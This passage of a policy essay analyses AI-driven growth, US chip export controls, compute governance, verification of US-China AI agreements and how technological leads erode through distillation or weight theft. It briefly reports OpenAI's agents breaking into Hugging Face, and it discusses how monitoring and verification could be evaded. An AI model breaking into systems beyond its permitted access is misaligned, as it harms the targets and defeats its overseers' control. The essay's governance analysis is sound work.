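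*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the links between such loops. Better technology in one field helps research in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. In one simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere lead to a mathematical singularity within six years.

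Hardware matters especially in this model because returns to chip research have diminished much less than returns in other fields. According to World Commerce Review, automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in producing ordinary goods and services. However, the six-year result leaves out bottlenecks, and even above the threshold, growth could take many decades to become explosive. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth will accelerate only after AI has taken over the vast majority of the tasks that hold it back. A chip factory has many such tasks, from installing machines to handling chemicals.

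The slower loops would also favour different countries. Forethought expects a software explosion to happen first in the United States. An explosion that also needed better chips would give more power to Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and one that needed robots and factories might heavily involve China and the Gulf states. If software alone isn't enough, the country with the best AI laboratories could lose its lead to one that builds chips, robots or factories faster.

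### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) takes its title from the period when industrial Europe pulled away from China. Tom Davidson's essay for Forethought considers a more extreme outcome, where one country comes to produce more than 99 percent of world output without attacking anyone. His argument depends on several premises.

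The argument assumes that a country's growth rate rises with its output once AI and robots can do all work. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect such an acceleration. Even if it happened, the leader would need more than half of world output to outgrow a bloc of all other countries, and the size of its majority would matter a great deal. If growth rates are proportional to output, the output of a leader that starts with 60 percent in theory becomes infinite when the rest of the world has only tripled its output. A leader that starts with 51 percent reaches that point only after the rest has grown about 25-fold.

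The United States produces about a quarter of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson suggests that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. The comparison works only if the ratio of American output to everyone else's rises eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, because a 25 percent share cannot itself rise eightfold. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output, so as a bloc they would need a smaller rise to reach the same level.

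The leader must also be able to manage without trading with other countries. No country can make advanced chips alone, and the United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third, which leaves the leader's share unchanged. In practice, the losses are unlikely to be equal. China might lose more than the United States, since Epoch AI estimates that it is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in semiconductor supply. Gradual separation would do less economic damage, and the leader could threaten it to get better terms of trade.

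Of the objections, copying worries Davidson most, because American AI would do much of its work in foreign factories and the first advanced robots might well be built abroad. A commenter on Forethought's essay argues that secrets would be easier to keep once AI did the research, because no human employees would know them. That might protect research methods, but a buyer could still take a robot apart to copy it.

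A leading bloc would then have to stay together. If countries with 51 percent of world output can leave the other 49 percent behind, a majority within the bloc could later do the same to the other members, so members might refuse to start. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could overcome this fear, and a single country would not face it in the same way.

Even then the lead might be temporary, because a leader that reached the limits of technology would stop growing and others would catch up. Davidson argues that a country could make its lead permanent by claiming most of the sun's energy while it was ahead, since less than a billionth of that energy reaches the Earth.

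Davidson thinks a single company is unlikely to overtake the rest of the world in physical capital. A company with $1 trillion of factories and robots would have to double them every month for nine months to exceed the $400 trillion held elsewhere. Davidson estimated a doubling time of about a year just after AGI, but later found faster growth more plausible if a software explosion came first.

Davidson thinks the country or bloc most likely to try to prevent copying is the United States and its allies, which could extend their existing export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

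## Export controls on chips

In October 2022, the US government began to require licences for selling China the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. Davidson would extend these export controls. They slow Chinese purchases, which widens the American hardware lead just as faster American spending would.

### What needs a licence

American controls now cover buying finished AI chips, the high-bandwidth memory that goes into them, and the machines to make them, as well as renting chips in another country. Renting has needed a licence only since November 2026.

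A company that wants to export a controlled product applies for a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS judges some applications case by case and refuses others by default. A sale to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary needs a licence just as a sale to the parent does. The rules also cover foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, so the US can control Nvidia chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan.

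BIS decides which chips are powerful enough to control mainly by a score called total processing performance. The score is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its score is about 15,800. Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips for China that stay within the limits in force at the time, such as the H20, which scores about 2,400.

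### Four years of reversals

American policy has changed direction several times. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) and Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describe most of the changes since 2025.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for the most powerful AI chips and for advanced chipmaking machines |
| October 2023 | Lower limits, which catch the slower chips Nvidia had designed for China |
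| December 2024 | Licences for high-bandwidth memory |
| January 2025 | A worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the next administration dropped in May without enforcing it |
| April 2025 | A halt to H20 sales |
| July 2025 | H20 sales allowed again |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, with 25 percent of H200 proceeds going to the US government |
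| November 2026 | Licences for large-scale remote access and for chip sales to five more countries |

Under the January 2026 rule, Nvidia can apply to sell China the H200, which calculates as fast as the H100 but has more memory. BIS considers each application individually and attaches security and supply requirements. The change does not apply to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are more than twice as fast.

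An export licence doesn't guarantee a sale, and deliveries of AI chips to China seem to have been far below the number approved. *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department approved shipments of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these chips in its latest quarter and has since stopped shipping them. Those sales would amount to about 80,000 chips at an assumed price of $30,000 each.

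Even a short relaxation has a lasting effect, because chips delivered before the rules tighten keep running afterwards.

### Renting chips abroad

Until November, a Chinese company that couldn't buy an Nvidia chip could usually rent one in another country. BIS had concluded in 2009 and reaffirmed in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). One supplier was Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm that put billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips into data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the capacity to large Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*.

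The new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires exporters to get a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives Chinese companies a significant amount of computing power. Exporters also need a licence to ship these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that they will reach unauthorised users. American companies' data centres in those five countries are exempt from this second requirement if the exporter reports the sales.

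"Significant" means a total score above 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s, compared with 300,000 in Colossus 1. A Chinese developer that wanted 100,000 H100s without a licence would have to spread them over more than 130 data centres, and the rule adds together sites that share work over a network. This would be hard for a developer training a leading model, which needs many chips working together. It would be easier for a company that only wants to run finished models, since small, separate sites can each serve their own customers. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis therefore expects Chinese laboratories to train models at home and run them abroad.

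The rule also exempts systems that recommend products or videos. The same chips can train language models, so operators will have to check what their Chinese customers run.

SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule appeared. If all of that were rental income, it would pay for about 700,000 H100s for a year at $2 an hour each. Some of the business may come back, because BIS can still grant licences.

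The Commerce Department may be half-hearted in enforcing the new rule on remote access. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, though BIS normally drafts its own. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, told The Wall Street Journal that this showed Commerce had resisted the rule "to the bitter end", according to TechSpot. Commerce must now decide which licences to grant under it.

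### A compute deficit in months

The case for the controls is that they reduce China's computing power, that less computing power means weaker or fewer AI systems, and that the resulting gap lasts long enough to matter. To judge how large the effects are, it helps to convert a shortage of chips into time. If both sides use equally good software and their effective compute grows at the same rate, the follower's delay is

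```
delay in years = log(deficit) / log(yearly growth factor)
```

With a fivefold deficit and tenfold growth, the delay is log 5 / log 10 = 0.70 years, or about 8 months.

| Follower's deficit | Delay at tenfold growth a year | Delay at hundredfold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3.6 months | 1.8 months |
| Fivefold | 8.4 months | 4.2 months |
| Sevenfold, about the present gap between China and the US | 10.1 months | 5.1 months |

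Faster growth shortens the delay but doesn't help the follower, which still has a fifth of the leader's effective compute in the fivefold case.

A country's deficit in computing power can also differ from that of its best laboratory. Suppose an American developer uses a tenth of American AI chips, and China gives half of its own to a single company. If China has a seventh as many chips as the US, the Chinese company would have about 70 percent as much computing power as the American one, a delay of less than two months. That would leave only half of China's chips for everyone else. Export controls may therefore do less to stop a determined government from building one leading model than to stop it from using AI throughout the economy.

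### Missing, smuggled and licensed chips

The controls have probably reduced China's supply, though nobody can observe what Chinese companies would have bought without them. Nvidia said in late 2023 that China and other restricted destinations had recently provided 20 to 25 percent of its data-centre revenue. If Chinese companies had ended up with a fifth of the world's AI computing power, they would have had the equivalent of about 4 million H100s at the end of 2025, compared with the 2 million or so they actually had. By this rough estimate, the controls halved China's computing power, a delay of three to four months at tenfold annual growth. The effect is smaller if Chinese companies would have invested too little to reach a fifth even without the controls.

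Smuggling is one reason why the US hardware advantage over China isn't larger. On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules. According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), this was the first time he had acknowledged that smugglers were getting the company's advanced chips into China.

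The testimony establishes that chips are smuggled, but not how many. SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI. At about 900 H100 equivalents per megawatt, roughly what OpenAI gets, that would be about 1.3 million H100 equivalents, or fewer if the chips are older. Epoch AI's central estimate was about half that, 660,000, but it covered only the period to the end of 2025, and its range includes 1.3 million.

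Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggling gave China about one and a half times the computing power it would otherwise have had, a gain of two months at tenfold growth. The full range of its estimates gives a gain of one to four months. Perfect enforcement might therefore have set China back nearly six months instead of three or four.

Legal sales could matter about as much as smuggling, so a government can undo the benefit of years of enforcement against smuggling by approving six months of licences. If all 879,000 approved chips had been H200s and had arrived, they would have increased China's stock at the end of 2025 by about 44 percent, or another two months.

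Political pressure now favours stricter enforcement. In the opening statements in Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, and its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, both attack chip diversion. Days before the hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require the smaller cloud companies that rent out its chips to verify their users' identities and locations, according to *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026).

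### Better algorithms on fewer chips

The best objection to the controls is that Chinese developers can make up for missing chips with better algorithms, and that scarcity gives them a strong reason to try. DeepSeek's success is the usual evidence. If better algorithms let a company train the same model with a fifth of the computation, they fully offset a fivefold shortage of chips.

A method that gets five times as much from each chip makes up for a fivefold shortage only while the leader keeps using its old software. If the leader adopts the method too, the gap is fivefold again. Efficiency gains help a follower catch up only if it finds more of them than the leader does or keeps them secret. Chinese developers often publish theirs, so American companies with more chips can use them too.

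The objection is stronger for any fixed level of ability, such as AI good enough to find software flaws or run a drone. With costs falling as fast as they have, a sevenfold shortage delays such a use by only about nine months. Export controls are better at limiting how much of the newest AI a rival can run and how much research the rival can do.

### How quickly each control works

A ban on sales works slowly because it affects only new chips. Suppose the US stopped all sales to China tomorrow, with no smuggling and no Chinese production, and the American chip stock tripled every year, as the world's did in 2025. The ratio of American to Chinese stock would triple in a year and grow fivefold in about eighteen months. If research sped up sharply within those eighteen months, the ban would not have had time to take full effect.

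The restriction on renting can work much faster because it reaches chips that are already in use. Data centres that were supplying Chinese companies before the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or stop. Training a leading model takes about that long.

Export controls on chipmaking machines take years to have much effect. The machines a factory already has keep working, so a ban limits output mainly when a chipmaker tries to expand or make more advanced chips. The long-term effect can still be large. Chinese chipmakers can't buy ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines, which print the finest patterns, so SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, uses older machines that have to expose some layers several times. This costs more and produces more defective chips.

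Epoch AI's estimates put Huawei's output of computing power in 2026 at just under 4 percent of Nvidia's. The world added the equivalent of about 13 million H100s in 2025. If it adds twice as many in 2026 and Nvidia makes 60 percent of them, a rough guess for Huawei's output would be the equivalent of 600,000 H100s. That is close to the central estimate of how much computing power had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, so Huawei, China's largest AI chip maker, still adds little compared with foreign supply.

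Huawei has also relied on foreign factories. In 2024 TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart, found a TSMC processor in one of Huawei's AI chips, although TSMC had stopped supplying the company four years earlier. Under a rule from January 2025, factories must presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless they have grounds to conclude otherwise. The November rule leaves factories fewer ways to overcome that presumption for processors from Chinese designers.

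Castellano (2026), in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, argues that the controls could help Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese chip makers by removing their strongest competitor. The Chinese government seems to agree, since its regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20 in 2025 even though the US allowed it. For now, a shortage of memory and good chipmaking machines holds Huawei back more than a shortage of customers. In the longer term, captive customers could help Huawei a great deal by funding its research and helping to improve its software, whose weakness is one reason many developers prefer Nvidia.

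The value of the controls depends on when one expects AI to become decisive. Someone who expects automated research around 2028 has good reason to accept the risk of helping Huawei, which is very unlikely to match Nvidia by then. For someone who expects it in the 2040s, a few months' delay now might not be worth a stronger competitor later.

### Fewer chips for the follower, more for the leader

Export controls could have their largest effect during an intelligence explosion. Suppose AI does all the research, each country's stock of chips stays fixed, and neither country copies the other. If research output rises in proportion to computing power, a follower with a fifth of the leader's chips would take five times as long at every step, so a speed-up that took the leader two years would take the follower ten. If output rises only with the square root of computing power, because researchers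 duplicate each other's work, the follower would need about four and a half years.

These delays are far longer than the 8 months and 4 months in the earlier example, which assumed that both sides' software improves equally fast. That assumption is reasonable if discoveries spread freely. The effect of the controls during an explosion therefore depends heavily on whether the leader can keep its algorithms secret.

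Export controls on chips limit deployment feedback less than they limit training. The H20 has about 15 percent of the H100's processing performance, but its memory is faster. Memory speed determines much of the time a model takes to generate an answer token by token, so a limit based on processing performance hinders training more than running models. Companies outside China can also download Chinese models and run them on their own chips. For related reasons, Sytsma suggests that controls on frontier AI may be "necessary but not sufficient".

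Export controls slow the hardware loop in China because companies with fewer chips can serve fewer customers and earn less to reinvest. These companies also can't spend the money they already have on the chips they want. In the US, the controls cost Nvidia some sales, but this does little harm to the hardware loop as long as other customers are waiting to buy.

In the Sytsma report's simulations, the follower restricts the leader to stop its lead from growing. US export controls do nearly the reverse, since the US is the leader and restricts the follower. The simulations show how often a follower can prevent a decisive advantage, so they are not evidence that American controls would prevent one.

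In the model, export controls on chips would make the lead more likely to widen by itself, because they slow the follower's progress in closing the hardware gap. In the earlier example of the hardware loop, this began once spending on AI infrastructure passed about 6 percent of GDP. If export controls halve the catch-up rate, so that λ_h is −0.1 instead of −0.2, it begins at about 3 percent.

An American official may see that as the policy's purpose. But the controls don't slow research in American laboratories, and they may speed it up while chips are scarce, since Nvidia can sell American developers the chips it can't sell to Chinese ones. The 879,000 chips that the Commerce Department approved for China would fill almost three data centres the size of Colossus 1.

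## Compute governance: monitoring and limiting computing power

An export licence determines who may receive a chip but not how the owner uses it. Compute governance also covers chips already in use, including those in the leading country, so it could slow the leader's research. Governments could start checking customers and sales records now, but most tools that could reveal or limit automated research are still prototypes or designs.

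### Why chips are easier to govern than algorithms

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) bases its case on four properties of AI chips. Large collections of chips are easy to detect, since 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts. A chip's owner can exclude other users, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed. Finally, very few companies make them.

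Production of the most advanced AI chips is still concentrated. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) puts TSMC's share at about 90 percent, and Huawei's output is still tiny next to Nvidia's. The largest data centres have also become harder to hide as they have grown, although satellite images don't show what the chips inside are doing. Keeping chips from Chinese developers has worked less well, because smugglers and foreign cloud companies have given them access. Chips remain easy to count, but the same number of chips can do more each year as software improves.

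### Chip registers and customer checks

Under a chip register, manufacturers and resellers would report every transfer of an AI chip, and auditors would compare the records with the chips they find. The register could begin with existing sales records, and IFP wants the Commerce Department to build one this way. If the world's stock of chips keeps tripling every year, a register that covers only new chips would include two thirds of the stock after one year and eight ninths after two. It would miss smuggled chips sold before it began. A reliable register also needs an identifier on each chip that is cheap to add and hard to forge, which Sastry and colleagues describe as an open problem.

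A US executive order in October 2023 required companies to report the location and size of large computing clusters, but the next administration revoked it in January 2025. The government had also proposed a rule to make regular reporting permanent, but never finalised it.

Cloud companies could check who their customers are, as banks do. They bill by the chip-hour, so they already know how much computing power each customer uses. The November rule on remote access gives them a reason to look more closely at Chinese customers. But a customer can split its work between several providers or rent through a front company. These checks also don't apply to a developer that owns its data centres. Sastry and colleagues warn that a regulator with everyone's usage records would be an attractive target for spies.

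### Training thresholds and automated research

Several laws cover developers based on how much computation they used to train a model. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 poses systemic risk. The 300,000 H100 equivalents in Colossus 1 could do 10^26 operations in about ten days if they ran at 40 percent of their top speed. Developers can estimate how many operations a model will need before training starts, and small companies stay well below the thresholds.

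However, a threshold on one large training run can miss automated research, which consists of many smaller experiments and a great deal of running finished models. In a year, Colossus 1 could do about 37 times as many operations as California's threshold. If a company divided them equally among 10,000 experiments, each would use less than half a percent of the threshold. This is a large omission, since by one estimate OpenAI's experiments in 2024 used nine times as much computing power as its final training runs. Running the automated researchers would not count toward the threshold either, because it is not training.

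These laws still cover the leading companies because of the large models they have trained. The threshold therefore identifies which companies to watch, but it does not show when one of them hands more of its research to AI. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes current compute governance as "a governance of training" and finds growing agreement that thresholds are useful for initial screening but not enough on their own.

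Developers can also make a model more capable without another large training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists three ways: letting a model reason for longer, training a smaller model on a larger one's answers, and fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1 percent of the original training compute. A regulator could instead add up all the computing power a company uses for research in a year. That total would include small experiments and the work of AI systems that do research, but the regulator would have to know which jobs are research.

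### Where a chip is and what it is doing

A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within five milliseconds can't be more than 500 kilometres away. A slow connection can make the chip seem further away but never closer. Someone who extracted the key could still fake the reply from a different machine.

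*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that location checks could make export controls cheaper to follow, because owners could prove that they still had their chips. The proposed Chip Security Act would make these checks compulsory in the US. However, they would do little about chip rental. According to IFP, the White House says that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3, the best Chinese model, on Nvidia chips it used through cloud services in Thailand. A location check would not have detected this, because the chips were where they were supposed to be.

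It is harder to find out what a chip is doing. Power meters are one option, since the first stage of training draws power in large, coordinated peaks, while serving users draws less power, more evenly. IFP reports early evidence that the two are easy to tell apart if nobody tries to disguise them, but we don't yet know whether meters would work against someone determined to cheat. Automated research would be especially hard to detect with meters, because an AI agent uses a chip in much the same way whether it works for a laboratory or a paying customer. Monitoring network traffic might help, since customers' requests come from outside.

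Inspectors could also rerun a random sample of the declared work and compare the results. If 2 percent of a data centre's work is not what the operator declared, 200 random checks have a 98 percent chance of finding at least one discrepancy. If only 0.1 percent is misdeclared, the chance falls to 18 percent. Spot checks are therefore much better at catching large violations than small ones. Both figures hold only if a rerun would expose any false declaration.

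A more speculative idea is to let a trusted AI read a company's code and data, report only whether it found a breach, and then wipe its memory. The company could try to trick the AI, so IFP expects a constant contest between the two. Even by optimistic estimates, IFP says, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical verification.

### Pausing work and limiting the number of chips

The pauses that Chan and colleagues propose for specific research jobs depend on who runs the servers. A cloud company can already cut off a customer, but a developer with its own servers has to stop the work itself. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI could shut them down because they were still running on its servers, but it could not have shut down a copy running elsewhere.

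A regulator might enforce a pause through future chips that work only with its permission. The chips could also exchange data at full speed only within an approved group, which would make it hard to combine thousands of them for one training run. Sastry and colleagues call this kind of enforcement "highly speculative" and warn that additions to chips could create new security holes. Limits on connections would do little to limit automated research, because small experiments and individual AI agents don't need thousands of connected chips.

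A government could instead limit the total supply of AI chips. Sastry and colleagues consider a production quota, which would raise prices and discourage investment in new factories. They also consider a reserve, in which governments buy most new chips at market prices and release them gradually. If the reserve held back half of the new chips, a stock that would have tripled in a year would double instead. At the recent rate of improvement, a chip held for six months would lose about an eighth of its value.

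### Which computing power a cap should cover

The table again uses the formula that gives research labour and experiment compute equal weight. In this hypothetical case, AI has increased research labour a hundredfold, the computing power for experiments has stayed the same, and every researcher is now an AI running on chips. The table shows research output when a cap halves different parts of the computing power, relative to an output of 1 before automation.

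| Computing power that the cap halves | Output at elasticity 0.5 | Output at elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.98 | 30.3 |
| Experiments only | 1.00 (down 50%) | 28.7 (down 5%) |
| AI researchers only | 1.96 (down 1%) | 16.3 (down 46%) |
| Both | 0.99 (down 50%) | 15.1 (down 50%) |

At an elasticity of 0.5, experiments are the bottleneck, so halving them halves output. At an elasticity of 2, the AI researchers can make up for most of the missing experiments by thinking more. The company could also use the idle chips to run more AI researchers, which might recover the rest of the loss. Whitfill and Wu got elasticity estimates of 2.58 and about zero from the same companies, so nobody can say in advance how well a cap on experiments alone would work.

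Halving all the research compute halves output in both cases, because the formula assumes that half as much of everything produces half as much research. A cap's design therefore matters as much as its size. A cap on all of a company's computing would be easier to check than one on research, but it would reduce the computing power available to customers.

Even a broad cap would only slow the research loop. If progress were half as fast at every stage, the tenfold speed-up that Chan and colleagues calculate would take 34 months instead of 17. The effect would be smaller if researchers duplicate each other's work. For example, if progress rises only with the square root of research effort, halving that effort slows progress by 29 percent.

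### Limits that rivals could check

The leader has little reason to cap its own computing power if a rival can secretly carry on. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, draw on 18 expert interviews to work out how two states could check each other. Each would have to show that its declared work is as described and follows the rules, that its known data centres do no undeclared work, and that it has no hidden ones. A state that wanted to cheat would try to evade the weakest check, so perfect monitoring of known sites is worth little if a state can easily hide another.

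Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent sources of evidence, which they call layers.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record their work for confidential analysis | States may not trust the chip's maker |
| Network taps | Devices compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
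| Analog sensors | Power meters estimate total use, and trusted computers rerun samples | Important technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | A small, loyal team may not talk |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

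States could fairly quickly set up the layers that rely on people, but a determined state could probably get around the technical layers until researchers have made much more progress. Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. That would include a large automated laboratory if inspectors count all its jobs together, but not a small group running a stolen model.

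*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. This is a sensible way to test a treaty, because a method that works only between friendly governments is of little use here. To define what an agreement should limit, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses thresholds on training compute as a stand-in, because researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to write a better rule.

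The most detailed proposal is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, also called Plan A, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the project, the two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through sales records and move them to data centres that both sides inspect. Companies would continue to train and sell AI, but only up to a capability limit that both countries raise together. The project estimates that governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips and that the monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare.

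A country could still do a lot with the remaining 1.5 percent. China had the equivalent of about 2 million H100s at the end of 2025, so it could hide about 30,000. These would need less than 40 megawatts and could reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations in a little over three months. The AI Futures Project calculates that a hidden programme would need more than ten years to produce an intelligence explosion, but that estimate depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, one of the least certain numbers in the field.

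The 98.5 percent figure also looks optimistic. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of China's smuggled chips differ by the equivalent of more than a million H100s. Inspectors with access to both countries' records would make better estimates, but smugglers have good reason not to keep accurate records.

Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the scheme still requires trust. Each country must trust the other's first declaration, the monitoring devices and the inspectors, and must believe its rival won't use inspections to spy. Friedman adds that even perfect monitoring can't give a country a reason to stay in the agreement once the balance of power has changed. These problems seem a better guide to the difficulty of the scheme than the number of missing chips, though arms-control treaties have lasted for decades under similar conditions.

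### A freeze or a tie

Any agreement would also have to settle what happens to the American lead. If both countries stopped adding chips, the US would keep about seven times as much computing power as China. If both had the same ceiling, China could catch up while the US waited. Plan A would leave them closer to even, since both countries would work under the same capability limit. Astral Codex Ten argues that China would accept because it is losing the race. For the same reason, American leaders would be harder to persuade, unless they fear losing control of AI more than losing the lead.

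*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, would limit training compute and track chips. It acknowledges that inspections could leak sensitive information and that the limits would hurt industry and financial markets, but argues that a race to superintelligence would be more dangerous.

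The US and China are discussing AI, but not yet anything this specific in public. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) reports that, after a summit that month, the US announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", without giving details, while China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control".

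The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) reports that no written statement after the talks included that commitment. None of these reported commitments limits computing power. IFP wants the dialogue to cover shared guidelines on automated research, which verification technologies the two countries would use, and whether they or a third party should do the auditing. Other countries would eventually have to be involved, because American and Chinese developers both use large data centres abroad.

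### Privacy, power and better algorithms

Monitoring every computer would seriously threaten privacy. Sastry and colleagues therefore want to exclude small-scale computing and chips that aren't meant for AI. Tracking a few thousand industrial customers is closer to existing rules on large cash payments than to watching what people do on their laptops. Trade secrets are harder to protect, since the records that would prove compliance could also reveal how a company trains its models.

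The ability to limit computing power may be more dangerous than the ability to monitor it. A government that ran a chip reserve could deny chips to a company it disliked, and one that could switch off chips remotely could threaten other countries with a shutdown. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. This would make abuse harder, but it would also slow emergency responses and let a rival government with a veto block them.

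Better algorithms weaken any fixed cap. If software efficiency triples every year, a training run that needs 300,000 chips today would need about 1,200 in five years. IFP uses a broader measure of efficiency, which may be growing at least tenfold a year. At that rate, the same run would need 3,000 chips in two years and 300 in three, when it would be too small for the methods Baker and colleagues describe. Regulators could lower the cap every year, but they would eventually have to inspect universities and ordinary businesses. A cap on large data centres can therefore delay dangerous capabilities for some years. Sastry and colleagues suggest using the most powerful chips in the meantime to build defences against what less powerful ones will later be able to do.

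## How leads erode: copying, open models and theft

A limit on chips restricts how much AI a country can run, but it doesn't stop the software from spreading. Economists call the spread of technology from leader to follower diffusion, and a lead can reinforce itself only if the leader improves faster than diffusion lets rivals catch up. If rivals could copy each improvement as soon as the leader made it, automated research would speed up everyone's progress and leave the gap in technology unchanged.

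### Ideas, capabilities and finished systems

| Route | What the follower gets | Rough delay |
|---|---|---|
| Published research | An idea | Months, to test it and train a model with it |
| Hired staff | Know-how, including what didn't work | Months from the recruit's arrival |
| Training on a rival's outputs | Part of a capability | Weeks or months from the day the rival sells access |
| Open models | A finished system | Hours to download, but the best open model is months behind |
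| Stolen model files | A finished system | Hours to transfer, after a break-in that may take far longer |

Ideas are slow to copy because the follower still has to build a system around them, and training a leading model takes about three months. Hiring helps the follower because researchers know things that papers leave out. In 2023, Schneider and Mittelsteadt argued in *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race* that hiring, espionage and open models would soon erode the Western lead in algorithms. Top Chinese firms could offer salaries in the millions, and some had laboratories in the San Francisco Bay Area, including one where Anthropic's Dario Amodei got his start in AI.

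Distillation means training a weaker model on a stronger rival's answers to many questions. It can be cheap. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, a million answers of 5,000 tokens each would cost $125,000. According to The Decoder, the US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's technology. Moonshot's Kimi K3 did well in general rankings but trailed American models by a wide margin at exploiting software flaws. Distillation could explain this gap if American services refuse most hacking requests, because refusals would give a developer little to train on. But the gap could also appear if a developer had simply put less effort into its model's hacking ability.

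A thief who takes the weights gets all of the model's capabilities. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in a little over two hours. The thief still needs chips to run the model, and the file doesn't contain the training data or the record of failed experiments that would help build the next one.

### What DeepSeek-R1 matched

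OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without publishing its method, but rivals could see that the approach worked. DeepSeek released R1 the following January. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts it 130 days behind the proprietary frontier at that point, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes it as a rival to o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. DeepSeek also published its method and the weights, so American companies could copy from it in turn.

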